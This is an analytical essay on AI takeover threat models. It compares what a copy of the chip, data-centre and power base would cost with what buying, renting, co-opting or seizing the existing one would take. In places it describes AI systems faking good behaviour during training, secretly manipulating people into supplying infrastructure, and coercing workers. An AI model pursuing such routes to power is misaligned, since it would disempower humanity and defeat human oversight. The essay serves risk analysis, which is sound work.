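# Building a new industrial base or capturing the existing one: costs, time and control in AI takeover scenarios

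## Why would an AI need factories, and how could it get them?

An AI system is software that runs only on machines somebody has to make, power and repair. The mines, chip factories, data centres and power plants that do this work today, along with their workers and suppliers, form an industrial base. An AI system that meant to act against human wishes for a long time would need to use one.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales uses "AI takeover" to mean AI systems actively seizing power and thereby disempowering humanity. By power he means, roughly, anything that helps many different agents pursue many different goals. This includes money and control of technologies for computing and generating energy, so chip plants and power stations would be a large part of what AI systems could seize. Much of the writing on takeover is concerned above all with one kind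 of disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. People could lose that influence and still keep their jobs, perhaps in the same factories. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how the same loss could happen more slowly, without any AI system seizing power, as AI displaces people from institutions bit by bit until humans can no longer command resources or influence outcomes.

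Whether the factories would still need people is a separate question. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed a test for this in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The test covers chips, power plants and robots as well as software, so a highly capable model with no robots to repair its power lines would probably fail. AI systems that killed everyone before passing the test would also destroy themselves. But Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and keep control while people still did key physical tasks for them.

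For now, those tasks include nearly everything. In another post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that output in any major sector would fall to zero without humans, since even machines like combine harvesters need people to run them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee, a journalist, disagree by decades about when that will change, but Lee did not dispute Cotra's guess that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI systems.

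### The chain behind a running chip

The links nearest to a working chip are the ones whose failure stops it soonest, so the chain is easiest to follow backwards.

An AI needs electricity above all, because chips stop computing when the power stops. Data centres have emergency batteries and generators, but these last only as long as their charge and fuel. Cooling matters almost as much, because a chip that overheats slows down and then shuts down. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, cites an International Energy Agency estimate that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or roughly 1.5% of the world's electricity.

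Large computing clusters also need constant repair because they have so many parts. *MCCL* (2026) gives an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, in which each network link lasts five years on average. With 100,000 links, one fails about every 26 minutes (43,800 hours divided by 100,000). A single such failure can halt a training run, because all the chips work in step. Running a finished model is less vulnerable to such failures, because small groups of chips can each serve their own users and a fault in one group leaves the others working.

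Only some GPU faults need a person to fix them. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied 855 days of logs from Delta, a research supercomputer in Illinois. They counted 63,253 GPU errors, though about three in five came from one defective card. Many of the serious faults could be fixed by resetting the card or rebooting the machine, which an AI system with the right passwords could do itself. A card that had come loose from its board or kept failing needed a person. Even with staff on hand, each machine was out of service for about seven minutes a day on average.

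IBM's AI clusters did worse, with hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If nobody repaired anything and every failure permanently disabled one machine, a fleet with those rates would lose between a fifth and nearly half of its machines in a year. That is a worst case, because a reboot fixes many faults, but it gives an idea of how long an abandoned data centre might remain useful.

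If the factories that make new chips shut tomorrow, the chips already installed would keep working, but operators would run short of spares and could not add capacity. Making new chips and building them into servers is the longest part of the supply chain. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn build the servers. Before that, a packaging plant joins each processor to stacks of very fast memory, which has three major suppliers (SK hynix, Samsung and Micron). If either the memory or the packaging stops, finished processors pile up unused. The processors come from a fab, a factory that makes computer chips on silicon wafers. TSMC, in Taiwan, runs the most important fabs. According to OECD figures that Marciniak cites, making a chip can take more than a thousand steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals. The lack of one cheap chemical of the right purity can hold up every later step.

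Chip fabs depend on other firms for equipment, software and materials. ASML, in the Netherlands, supplies the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. If ASML closed, fabs could keep using the machines they have until they needed a part or a service engineer, but nobody could equip a new fab for the most advanced chips. Losing the design software, which comes mainly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, would do damage even more slowly, since fabs could keep printing old designs. If the makers of wafers and gases or the mines that supply sufficiently pure quartz shut down, the rest of the supply chain could run only as long as stocks lasted. No country has the whole chain. The United States is strong in design and software, South Korea in memory and Japan in materials, and each depends on the others.

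### Why the chips need replacing

Chips wear out slowly. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke cites the failure records of Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Of the GPUs closest to the cold air in its cabinets, more than 95% survived three years and more than 90% survived six. More than 60% of those furthest from the cold air also survived six years. Google and Microsoft have retired several AI chips from their clouds seven to nine years after launch, and Zeoli (2026) notes in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that none of those chips had stopped working.

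They lose their commercial value sooner, although people disagree about how much sooner. Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates estimates that AI hardware stays profitable for about three years, because each new generation does far more computing with the same electricity. Tully (2026) reports in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* that the companies themselves spread the cost over five or six years, and that Andy Jassy of Amazon defends that figure. Epoch AI, a research group, measured only how long a chip design stays in use for training the very largest models, and found a median of 3.9 years from release for modern designs.

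Which of these lifetimes matters would depend on whether the AI system had competitors. Without any, it could run old chips until they broke, and might get most of a decade of use from them. If people elsewhere kept buying newer chips, it would fall behind within a few years. Either way, it would eventually need new chips and the fabs to make them.

### What a factory costs and what its owner is worth

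It is easy to confuse the cost of building a factory, the total value of its owner's shares, and the amount the owner spends each year on buildings and machines. For a hypothetical company with one factory, these might be $10 billion, $30 billion and $2 billion.

The 10 is the replacement cost, the cost today of building assets that do the same work as the existing ones. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, stresses that replacing a chip means replacing the amount of useful computing it does, not buying the same chip. As computing gets cheaper, the replacement cost of an old data centre's chips can drop well below what the owner paid for them.

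The 30 is the market value, the price of all the firm's shares. It can be three times the cost of the factory because shareholders also have a stake in things such as patents, customer relationships and a trained workforce, and above all a claim on the profits that investors expect. It can fall below the factory's cost of 10 if the factory loses money.

The 2 is capital expenditure, or capex, which is what a firm spends in a year on long-lived assets such as buildings, machines and servers. Some of that money only replaces assets that have worn out or gone out of date. Brightman told Tully that only about a third of what the big cloud companies spend on AI equipment adds capacity. At that rate, the company would need fifteen years to build a second factory, compared with five if all its capex added capacity.

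An outsider who wanted this factory's output could pay 10 to copy the factory or 30 to buy its owner. Directing the 2 a year, or just placing the orders that keep the factory busy, might cost much less than either.

### Five routes to an industrial base

An AI system, or people acting for it, could build its own factories, paying the full replacement cost of every link in the supply chain for which it does not want to depend on others. Building would still require many people's consent. Toolmakers, export licensing authorities, planners and the grid operator could each refuse to cooperate. Marciniak cites a Chilean court's decision in 2024 to partly annul the approval of a Google data centre, after which Google withdrew the design. In Denmark, the government proposed in 2026 that hospitals, the armed forces and households with heat pumps could go ahead of large data centres in the queue for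 a grid connection.

An AI system could also buy companies that already own what it needs. It would usually have to pay more than their market value, because shareholders tend to want a premium. A majority of the votes is normally enough for control, so in the invented example a little over $15 billion might be enough. Shareholders would have to agree to sell, and competition authorities and governments that screen investments could object. The AI system would probably also need a person or a company to hold the shares for it.

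Renting chips is far cheaper at first. According to Zeoli, a one-year contract for an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026. At that price, 10,000 of them would cost about $206 million a year, and the tenant wouldn't have to find a building or a repair crew. Only the cloud company has to consent, but it can also cut the tenant off. It may also have nothing to rent out, since on-demand capacity had sold out that spring. Renting also gives the tenant no control over the factories that make the chips or the power plants that run them.

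Co-option means gaining the use or direction of assets without force, through orders, contracts, shares, management or government. A customer big enough to fill a factory's order book has some say in what the factory makes, and so does an AI system that managers have put in charge of planning. The cost ranges from the price of an order down to almost nothing. Owners and managers consent, though perhaps without knowing to what. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that AI systems with goals at odds with human interests would fake good behaviour during training and afterwards to gain power later. Cotra thinks such systems could manipulate people into supplying them with infrastructure, perhaps in secret. This might not take much trickery, because she expects chipmakers and their suppliers to race to automate their own plants as soon as AI can do the work,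 since that is faster and cheaper.

The last route is seizure, which means taking assets from their owners by force or coercion. Its costs are the force used and the damage done. The attacker would still need parts from countries it may not control and, until machines can do the work, people who know how to run a fab. This dependence on people is why Cotra wants somebody to count the people AI systems depend on. If the number fell to a few thousand or a few hundred, she told Lee, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors would start to matter a lot. Coercion is a much bigger undertaking if the systems depend on tens of millions.

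Capture means either co-option or seizure. An AI system could combine routes, for instance by renting chips to earn money and spending it on orders that give it leverage over suppliers.

One argument is that any realistic AI takeover must go through the existing economy, because building a new industrial base would cost trillions of dollars and no AI system could raise and spend that much without people noticing and stopping it.

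## What would it cost to replace the chip plants, data centres and power plants?

Replacing the machinery that AI runs on would cost about $1 trillion to $4 trillion. That would cover data centres to match today's, power stations to run them, and enough chip plants to replace the chips as they age. Replacing the wider economy that supplies and repairs all this might cost another $5 trillion to $55 trillion. The ranges are wide partly because some of the data behind them are poor, and partly because it is unclear how much a builder would need to own.

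### Three ways to price a copy

The simplest method is to multiply the number of fabs, or the gigawatts of data centre capacity, by the cost of building each one new. This estimate tends to be too high because it prices every asset as new when many are half worn out. The price of a server also includes its maker's profit, which a builder making its own servers would not have to pay. But the estimate can also be too low, because the price of a new fab applies only if ASML and hundreds of other suppliers exist and are willing to sell.

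A second method adds up what owners spent in past years, then corrects for wear and changes in price. Suppose a firm bought a machine for $100 million five years ago, such machines last ten years, and their price has since risen by 20%. A new one would cost $120 million, and the old one has half its life left, so the old one is counted at $60 million. If the statistician assumed a life of six years instead, the same machine would be counted at $20 million, even if it still ran well. The method also leaves out what the firm paid in wages, such as for the years its engineers spent learning to use the machine.

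The third method estimates replacement cost from company accounts. Firms report the value of their property, plant and equipment both gross (what they paid for everything they still own) and net (that amount minus depreciation). Net figures are usually far too low, because accountants write machines down to zero while the machines still work. Gross figures are better, but they mix prices from different years and leave out most of what the firm rents and everything its suppliers own.

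### Data centres

Data centres are the biggest item in the minimum, and their size determines how many new chips a builder would need each year.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost of an AI data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which is the power that the servers and networking equipment can draw. About $26 billion of this is for the servers and network, and $12 billion is for the building, land, cooling and electrical works. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), Epoch AI's figure was $44 billion, including $30 billion for IT hardware. Both figures come to about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, which also includes the electricity for cooling and other overheads.

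Finding out how much data centre capacity exists, in gigawatts, is harder because companies often don't disclose it. Epoch AI estimates it from the cooling equipment visible in satellite photographs. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, so the number and size of the fans on its roof roughly indicate how much power it uses. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates from this method were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Permits for backup generators also help in estimating capacity.

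Epoch AI has found 99 sites this way, with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of facility power between them. It thinks these hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of December 2026, though the true share could plausibly be anything from 30% to 79%. Scaling up gives a world total:

- central estimate: 15.7 ÷ 0.46 = 34 gigawatts, which at $38 billion each comes to $1.3 trillion
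- low estimate: 15.7 ÷ 0.79 = 20 gigawatts, or $0.76 trillion
- high estimate: 15.7 ÷ 0.30 = 52 gigawatts, or $2.0 trillion

In the central case, servers and networks account for about $0.9 trillion and the rest for $0.4 trillion. The 34-gigawatt figure may be an underestimate because the 46% used in the scaling is a share of computing, not power. The database mostly covers sites that opened in 2024 or later, whose chips do more computing per watt. The older sites it misses probably use more electricity for the same amount of computing.

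A separate count gives some support to the satellite estimate. Epoch AI multiplied the number of AI chips sold by their rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, cooling and everything else. By this count, running all the chips sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts of facility power. The satellite method implies 44 gigawatts a year later (20.4 ÷ 0.46). Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that data centre power needs have roughly doubled each year, which would bring the 30 gigawatts closer to 60 by then. All these figures lie within the satellite count's range, but they will soon be out of date, since the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate.

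The second method, adding up past spending, gives a similar total. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $224 billion on capex in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, with $600 billion to $700 billion projected for 2026. If the 2026 figure is $650 billion and everything wears out evenly over five years, then half of the 2024 spending, 70% of the 2025 spending and 90% of the 2026 spending would be left at the end of 2026. That comes to $112 billion + $289 billion + $585 billion, or just under $1 trillion. This total is too high because it includes non-AI assets such as Amazon's warehouses, and too low because it leaves out every other company, so its rough agreement with $1.3 trillion is partly luck.

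Unit costs could also be wrong. A gigawatt of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems could cost up to $47 billion, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. OpenAI's Stargate programme looks even more expensive. Quartz reports $400 billion for about seven gigawatts, or about $57 billion per gigawatt, although these are plans and may include other things. Building somewhere cheaper would save only a small share of the total. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that constructing a 400-megawatt data centre, before any hardware, costs about $2.4 billion in China and $4 billion in the United States. The same 40% saving on Epoch AI's $12 billion would be less than $5 billion out of $38 billion.

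The true replacement cost could be a good deal lower, partly because new chips could do the same computing with fewer gigawatts. According to Epoch AI's hub announcement, customers had received the equivalent of roughly 15 million H100s by late 2025. The largest site today, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s running on 1.246 gigawatts of IT power, or about 1.2 million per gigawatt. At that density, the whole 2025 stock would need less than 13 gigawatts of IT power and cost about $480 billion, compared with $900 billion if the 30 gigawatts of facility power are priced at $30 billion each. The saving on today's stock would be smaller, because more of it is already new.

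The other is profit. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* quotes Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, who estimates that the foundry making the main processors gets only about $1.1 billion per gigawatt, or 2.5% to 3% of the data centre's cost. Much of the rest of a chip's price goes to its designer. Rasgon calculates that switching to chips on which the designer earns a margin of around 50% would buy nearly 19% more racks for the same money, a saving of about 16% per rack. An AI system that designed its own chips and had its own fabs would save more than that, but it would have to pay for the fabs.

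These are all one-off costs, but the servers need replacing every few years. Epoch AI puts the full annual cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $8.5 billion, including wear, electricity, staff, repairs and a return on the money invested. This would rise to about $13 billion if the IT equipment lasted only three years, and fall to $7 billion if it lasted seven. At those rates, 34 gigawatts would cost between $240 billion and $440 billion a year.

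### Chip plants

TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, gives the best recent indication of what a modern fab costs. The company planned to spend $12 billion there in 2020 and now plans to spend $265 billion, but official descriptions disagree about what that will buy. The Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) lists ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, which works out at $26.5 billion per fab if the other buildings cost nothing. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) gives a total of 12 chip and packaging plants, or about $22 billion each. TSMC itself lists only six fabs, two packaging plants and the research centre under current plans, and says it intends to build "several more" fabs and more packaging.

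The cost per fab is easier to estimate from the separate instalments. The first three fabs came to $65 billion, or nearly $22 billion each. In March 2025 TSMC added $100 billion for three more fabs, two packaging plants and the research centre, according to GPEC's *TSMC announces $100 billion investment for fabs, packaging and R&D in Arizona*. If those fabs cost $22 billion to $25 billion each, between $25 billion and $35 billion would remain for the other three buildings. The latest $100 billion, added in July 2026, pays for four fabs by Arizona's count, or $25 billion each, and a little less if some of it goes on packaging.

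So $25 billion is a reasonable price for one of the most advanced fabs. But it is an announced price, and companies have reasons to announce large numbers. The Commerce Department presented the July increase as a result of a trade deal between the United States and Taiwan.

Chip plants cost more to build and run in Arizona than in Taiwan. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), by the Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry's trade association, estimates that a plant in the United States costs 25% to 50% more over ten years than one in Asia. Subsidies directly explain 40% to 70% of that gap. Taiwan's incentives were worth 25% to 30% of a plant's ten-year cost, and America's only 10% to 15%. A subsidy moves part of the bill to taxpayers but doesn't reduce the steel or engineers the plant needs, so somebody building without government support would have to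 pay the whole bill. The price gap for finished wafers seems to be smaller. Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, said in 2025 that chips from the Arizona site cost 5% to 20% more than the same chips from Taiwan.

These figures can be checked against TSMC's accounts. The company's *Consolidated Condensed Balance Sheet* (2026) lists its plant and equipment at $134.8 billion, net of depreciation, at the end of June 2026. Its *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives the gross cost as NT$9,985 billion, or $313 billion at the company's exchange rate of NT$31.918 to the dollar. Depreciation therefore accounts for $178 billion.

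The net figure understates what it would cost to build a second TSMC, because the company's machinery loses book value faster than it loses usefulness. TSMC has written off 69% of what it paid for its machinery. In the first half of 2026 it retired or sold assets that had cost NT$81 billion, 97% of which it had already written off. This suggests that most equipment keeps working until it is fully written off, and some of it probably for longer.

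The gross figure is closer to the replacement cost, but it is still inexact. It includes about $32 billion of unfinished construction and equipment that TSMC is still installing, which makes no chips yet. It includes almost no land, because TSMC leases the sites for its plants. Most of the fabs are in Taiwan and many are old, so rebuilding them in Arizona would cost more than building them originally did.

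### What it would take to copy the whole chip industry

The only published estimate here that covers an entire supply chain is now dated. In April 2021, during a global chip shortage, BCG and SIA estimated that for every major region of the world to make all its own chips would cost $900 billion to $1,225 billion up front, plus $45 billion to $125 billion a year in extra running costs. A summary, SIA and BCG's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), rounded the up-front cost to at least $1 trillion and estimated that chips would cost 35% to 65% more.

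Their total breaks down as follows:

| Part of the supply chain | Up-front cost, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Making and packaging chips | 755–785 |
| Chip-making equipment | 90–275 |
| Chip design | 30–95 |
| Materials | 15–40 |
| Design software and basic circuit designs | 10–30 |

The low end assumes one local supplier of each product in each region, and the high end assumes three. The estimate covers only demand in 2019. It includes 5 to 15 years of research before the first sales of design, software and equipment, but assumes that no company tries and fails. BCG and SIA, which wrote the estimate, were arguing against self-sufficiency and for a subsidy programme of $20 billion to $50 billion, so a high total helped their case.

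The manufacturing figure is still useful, because the plants it covers would equal 40% of the world's capacity. Dividing by 0.4 gives about $1.9 trillion for all the world's chip factories at 2021 prices. Taiwan had 20% of the capacity, so its share would be $380 billion. BCG and SIA separately estimated that replacing Taiwan's contract chip makers would take at least $350 billion and three years. TSMC is by far the largest of those companies, and its plant, before depreciation, is now valued at $313 billion. The last three dollar figures are broadly similar, even though they come from methods with different flaws.

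The industry has grown a lot since 2021, with encouragement from governments. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 offered $39 billion in grants and a 25% tax credit, and the follow-up report, *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), projected around $2.3 trillion of private investment. A copy of today's entire chip industry would therefore cost well over $2 trillion. But an AI system wouldn't need most of it, such as the plants that make chips for washing machines.

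### How few fabs would be enough?

Logic chips below 10 nanometres, the class that includes AI processors, accounted for only 2% of the world's wafer capacity in 2019, according to BCG and SIA.

Rasgon's numbers can be used to estimate how many fabs an AI system would need to renew its chips. The foundry receives about $1.4 billion for each gigawatt of servers, $1.1 billion for the main processors and $0.3 billion for the ordinary processors that accompany them. If 34 gigawatts of servers last five years, the AI system must replace 6.8 gigawatts a year, which is worth about $9.5 billion to the foundry. TSMC took in $76 billion in the first half of 2026, or $152 billion at an annual rate, so $9.5 billion is about 6% of its revenue. The same share of its $313 billion of gross plant is roughly $20 billion, less than the price of one new fab.

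Even in a bad case, with 52 gigawatts of servers that last only three years, the same calculation gives $24 billion a year of foundry work and $50 billion of plant. That is two fabs, far less than a second TSMC. The real figure may be a little higher, because AI chips come from TSMC's newest and most expensive plants and the calculation uses the company's average. A careful builder would probably want a spare fab anyway.

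Memory chips need a separate fab. BCG and SIA estimated the same ten-year cost for an advanced memory fab as for an advanced logic fab ($30 billion to $40 billion, including running costs), so $25 billion is a fair guess at what a memory fab costs to build today. Memory accounted for a third of the world's wafer capacity in 2019, and replacing all of that capacity would have cost about $630 billion by the same calculation as before. A builder who wanted only enough memory for its own servers could start with one plant.

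Packaging is cheaper than chipmaking. Firms that specialise in packaging and testing spend around 15% of their revenue on buildings and machines, compared with around 35% for foundries. The two packaging plants and the research centre in Arizona appear to cost a total of $25 billion to $35 billion, so $10 billion for one packaging plant seems about right. The builder would also need a plant for the simpler chips that manage power and read sensors. BCG and SIA put the ten-year cost of an advanced plant of this type at $10 billion to $15 billion, so $10 billion is a generous allowance for building it alone.

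The four plants would cost $70 billion in total, not including the tools to equip a fifth. A builder needs the same kinds of chip-making machine for one fab as for fifty, so the cost of developing them doesn't shrink with the size of the order. ASML spent $8 billion bringing its extreme-ultraviolet machines into production, after laboratories in several countries had worked on the underlying physics for decades. Each machine has about 100,000 parts from more than 5,000 suppliers, and the $8 billion doesn't include the cost of replacing those suppliers.

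BCG and SIA's estimate of $90 billion to $275 billion is the best available figure for equipment, but it is for a different situation. It is too high in one respect, because it covers several regions each developing their own toolmakers, and a single builder needs only one set. It is too low in another, because some of those regions already had excellent toolmakers, and a builder starting from nothing would not. There is no good way to tell which error is larger.

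Materials add at least $15 billion, a small figure because most of them are cheap. In 2019, for example, the world bought only about $250 million of C4F6, an etching gas. But a plant that has tuned its process to C4F6 cannot use another gas instead, so the builder would have to make C4F6 or keep buying it.

The low estimate for chips is $175 billion, made up of $70 billion for the four plants, $90 billion for equipment and $15 billion for materials. This assumes that the AI system writes its own design software and designs its own chips at little cost, which is perhaps the most plausible part of the scenario. The high estimate is BCG and SIA's full $1,225 billion, which would pay for 40% of the world's 2019 capacity and a complete set of suppliers, with a large margin for mistakes.

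### Power plants

Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt includes substations and cables but not power stations, because Epoch assumes that the data centre buys its electricity from the grid. A builder that wanted to own its power supply would have to pay for power stations as well.

The cost of power plants varies widely, and every $1,000 per kilowatt adds up to $1 billion per gigawatt. Simple gas turbines have cost about $1,000 per kilowatt, and efficient gas plants now cost $2,000 to $3,000, partly because turbine makers have long order backlogs. Nuclear costs vary even more. Constellation expects to spend about $1.6 billion, or $1,900 per kilowatt, on restarting an existing 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost about $35 billion for 2.2 gigawatts, or $16,000 per kilowatt. Solar panels are cheap per kilowatt but produce nothing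 at night, so they would need several times the capacity and a lot of batteries.

AI's own load is about 44 gigawatts of facility power, with a range of 26 to 68. Data centres typically use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, but power stations must be able to meet the peak. At $2,000 per kilowatt, gas plants for the full 44 gigawatts would cost $88 billion. The low estimate is $26 billion (26 gigawatts at $1,000 per kilowatt) and the high estimate is about $200 billion (68 gigawatts at $3,000). Using only new reactors would not be necessary, but at Vogtle's price it would raise the central estimate to $700 billion.

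Power therefore adds 10% or less to the cost of a data centre if it comes from gas. Ostrovsky similarly argues that operators who can afford the chips can usually afford the electricity bills. The amount of power is still large, at about six times the capacity of the biggest power plant in the United States and more than a third of the 120 gigawatts that all of American industry used on average in 2025.

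Replacing a whole grid would cost far more. The United States has about 1,300 gigawatts of generating capacity, so replacing its power stations at $1,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt would cost $1.3 trillion to $3.9 trillion, not including wires, poles and transformers. Joshua Rhodes, an energy researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, estimated in 2017 that replacing the entire American grid would cost almost $5 trillion, although its depreciated value was only $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. TSMC's gross and net figures differ by a similar factor. The world has roughly 10,000 gigawatts of generating capacity, which would cost $10 trillion to $30 trillion to build new. AI's load is less than half of one per cent of that capacity.

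### Everything else

A chip plant needs pumps, the pump maker needs steel, and the steelworks needs lorries and roads. Nobody has traced and priced all these links, but national statistics show how much all of an economy's buildings and machines would cost.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates the value of the country's fixed assets by adding up past investment and adjusting for wear and price changes. In 2023, American businesses had about $35 trillion of buildings, equipment, software and research, and governments had about $20 trillion, much of it in roads, schools and water systems. Homes were worth more than $30 trillion. These values are after depreciation, so building everything new would cost considerably more.

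The World Bank's similar measure for the whole world, called produced capital, was about $360 trillion in 2018. This includes urban land, which the Bank values at 24% of everything else. Land can't be manufactured, and removing it leaves about $290 trillion (360 ÷ 1.24). That is an upper limit on the replacement cost, but not a very informative one, because it also includes assets such as hotels and shopping centres.

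One rough way to estimate how much capital AI depends on is to start with the number of people who sustain it. Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI systems. American businesses have about $260,000 of capital per worker ($35 trillion divided by roughly 135 million workers). If AI needs 20 million workers, equipping them to the same standard would cost about $5 trillion. If it needs 80 million, it would cost about $21 trillion.

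This estimate could be too high or too low. Many of the workers concerned are in countries where each worker has far less equipment, so a faithful copy might be cheaper. But a copy run by machines would also need robots, and 20 million of them at, say, $50,000 each would add $1 trillion. It would also need some of the roads and water systems that governments own. A business that sells to the whole world can make very specialised things cheaply, and a small closed economy would lose much of that advantage.

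A high estimate is $55 trillion, which would cover everything American businesses and governments own except homes. This total includes power stations and grids. An economy of that size could probably support a complete chip industry, although the United States does not have one today.

### Low and high totals

The table combines these costs for a minimum base and a replica. The minimum base keeps today's amount of AI computing running and renews it, but still buys ordinary supplies such as steel and pumps from the existing economy. The replica adds the supporting economy, so it needs no outside suppliers.

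| | Low, $ trillion | High, $ trillion | What separates low from high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 0.8 | 2.5 | 20 gigawatts at $38 billion each, or 52 at $47 billion |
| Chip plants, tools and materials | 0.2 | 1.2 | four plants and one set of suppliers, or BCG and SIA's full estimate |
| Power stations for AI | 0.03 | 0.2 | 26 gigawatts at $1,000 per kilowatt, or 68 at $3,000 |
| **Minimum base** | **1.0** | **3.9** | |
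| Supporting economy | 5 | 55 | equipment for 20 million workers, or all American business and public assets |
| **Replica of the supporting economy** | **6** | **59** | |

The total counts some data centres and fabs twice, because the American figures already include those in the United States. This error is small compared with the others.

The total depends far more on how much is copied than on any price. Building the replica instead of the minimum base multiplies the total by six in the low case and by fifteen in the high case, whereas even a large error in the cost of a fab would barely change it.

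The cost of the minimum base depends most on the number of gigawatts. Going from 20 to 52 gigawatts at the same price adds $1.2 trillion, while using Vera Rubin prices for the central figure of 34 adds about $0.3 trillion. An AI system also need not match everything the world has today. With a single gigawatt, slightly less than Colossus 2, the data centre would cost only $38 billion and its power station perhaps $2 billion, but the four chip plants and their suppliers would still cost $175 billion. The low estimate therefore cannot fall much below $200 billion, however little computing the builder wants, unless it keeps buying chips or chip-making tools from others.

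## How do those costs compare with what the owners are worth and spend each year?

The companies that own today's chip plants and data centres are worth far more than a copy of the plants would cost. TSMC's market value, for instance, is about six times what the company paid for its buildings and machines. Buying the owners is therefore an expensive way to get their machines, which counts against the view that an AI system would have to take over existing industry because it could not afford to build its own. A building cost in the trillions of dollars is also less out of reach than it sounds, since nine cloud companies are on course to spend almost $1 trillion in 2026 alone.

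### What the owners are worth

Chip companies' share prices moved so much in 2026 that values from different months are hard to compare. *The largest semiconductor companies by market cap* (2026), a broker's ranking, gives the chip companies' values on 5 May. EY's *US tech companies continue to dominate global stock markets* (2026) gives values on 30 June for two of the largest hyperscalers (companies that run very large cloud data centres). Nvidia was worth $4.8 trillion on both dates.

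| Company | Main business | Market value, $ trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | designs AI chips | 4.8 (5 May) |
| TSMC | makes chips for other companies | 2.1 (5 May) |
| Samsung | memory chips, phones | 1.0 (5 May) |
| SK hynix | memory chips | 0.70 (5 May) |
| Micron | memory chips | 0.65 (5 May) |
| ASML | machines that print chips | 0.53 (5 May) |
| Alphabet | Google's search, advertising and cloud | 4.3 (30 June) |
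| Microsoft | software and cloud | 2.8 (30 June) |

These eight add up to about $17 trillion, 4 to 17 times the cost of the minimum base. Adding Amazon and Meta would widen the gap. PwC's *Global Top 100 companies* (2026) puts the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) at 37% of the value of the world's hundred largest listed companies. A summary of the same ranking by the Taiwanese news agency 中央社, *PwC報告：輝達奪下全球市值王 台積電擠進10大* (2026), gives the total for all hundred as $51.8 trillion on 31 March, so the seven were worth about $19 trillion.

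Much of that money would pay for things an AI system doesn't need. Alphabet's price includes Google's advertising business, and Samsung's includes its phone business. Nvidia, the most valuable company in the table, owns hardly any factories and no fabs, so a buyer would get its chip designs, its software and its place in TSMC's order book.

Market values can also change far faster than companies can build factories. SK hynix was worth about $700 billion on 5 May. By 22 June its value had reached 2,080 trillion won, according to The Business Times' *SK Hynix overtakes Samsung to become South Korea's most valuable company* (2026). At 1,400 to 1,500 won to the dollar, that is more than $1.3 trillion, roughly double its value seven weeks earlier.

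Prices can fall just as quickly. On 1 December, 62 chip-related companies gained more than $500 billion between them, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网 (*英伟达与博通强势领涨 芯片股一日增5000亿市值*, 2026), but Nvidia was still about 35% below its October peak. The next day it lost another $119 billion and closed at $3.66 trillion (卢, *英伟达市值一夜蒸发7900亿元*, 2026). These figures imply that Nvidia had lost about $2 trillion in value since October, more than the central estimate for replacing all the world's AI data centres. The chips and buildings were all still there, so a buyer who could wait for a slump would save more than one who found a way to build fabs at half price.

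### What they spend

Quartz's capital spending totals cover only Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The totals are $224 billion for 2024, $413 billion for 2025 and a projected $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026.

TrendForce, a market research firm, counts nine companies, the same four plus Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports TrendForce's October 2026 forecast that their capital spending will reach $957 billion in 2026, up 106% on the year before. That implies about $465 billion in 2025. TrendForce also raised its forecast for growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%, which would take the total above $1.5 trillion.

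The two totals are consistent for 2025, when the four American companies would have accounted for nearly 90% of the nine-company figure, but they are hard to reconcile for 2026. If the four spent only $650 billion, the other five would have to spend about $300 billion, some six times as much as in 2025. More likely, the four have raised their plans. At 90% of the total, they would be spending around $850 billion.

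TrendForce's total leaves out some large builders, including SpaceXAI, and includes some spending that has little to do with AI.

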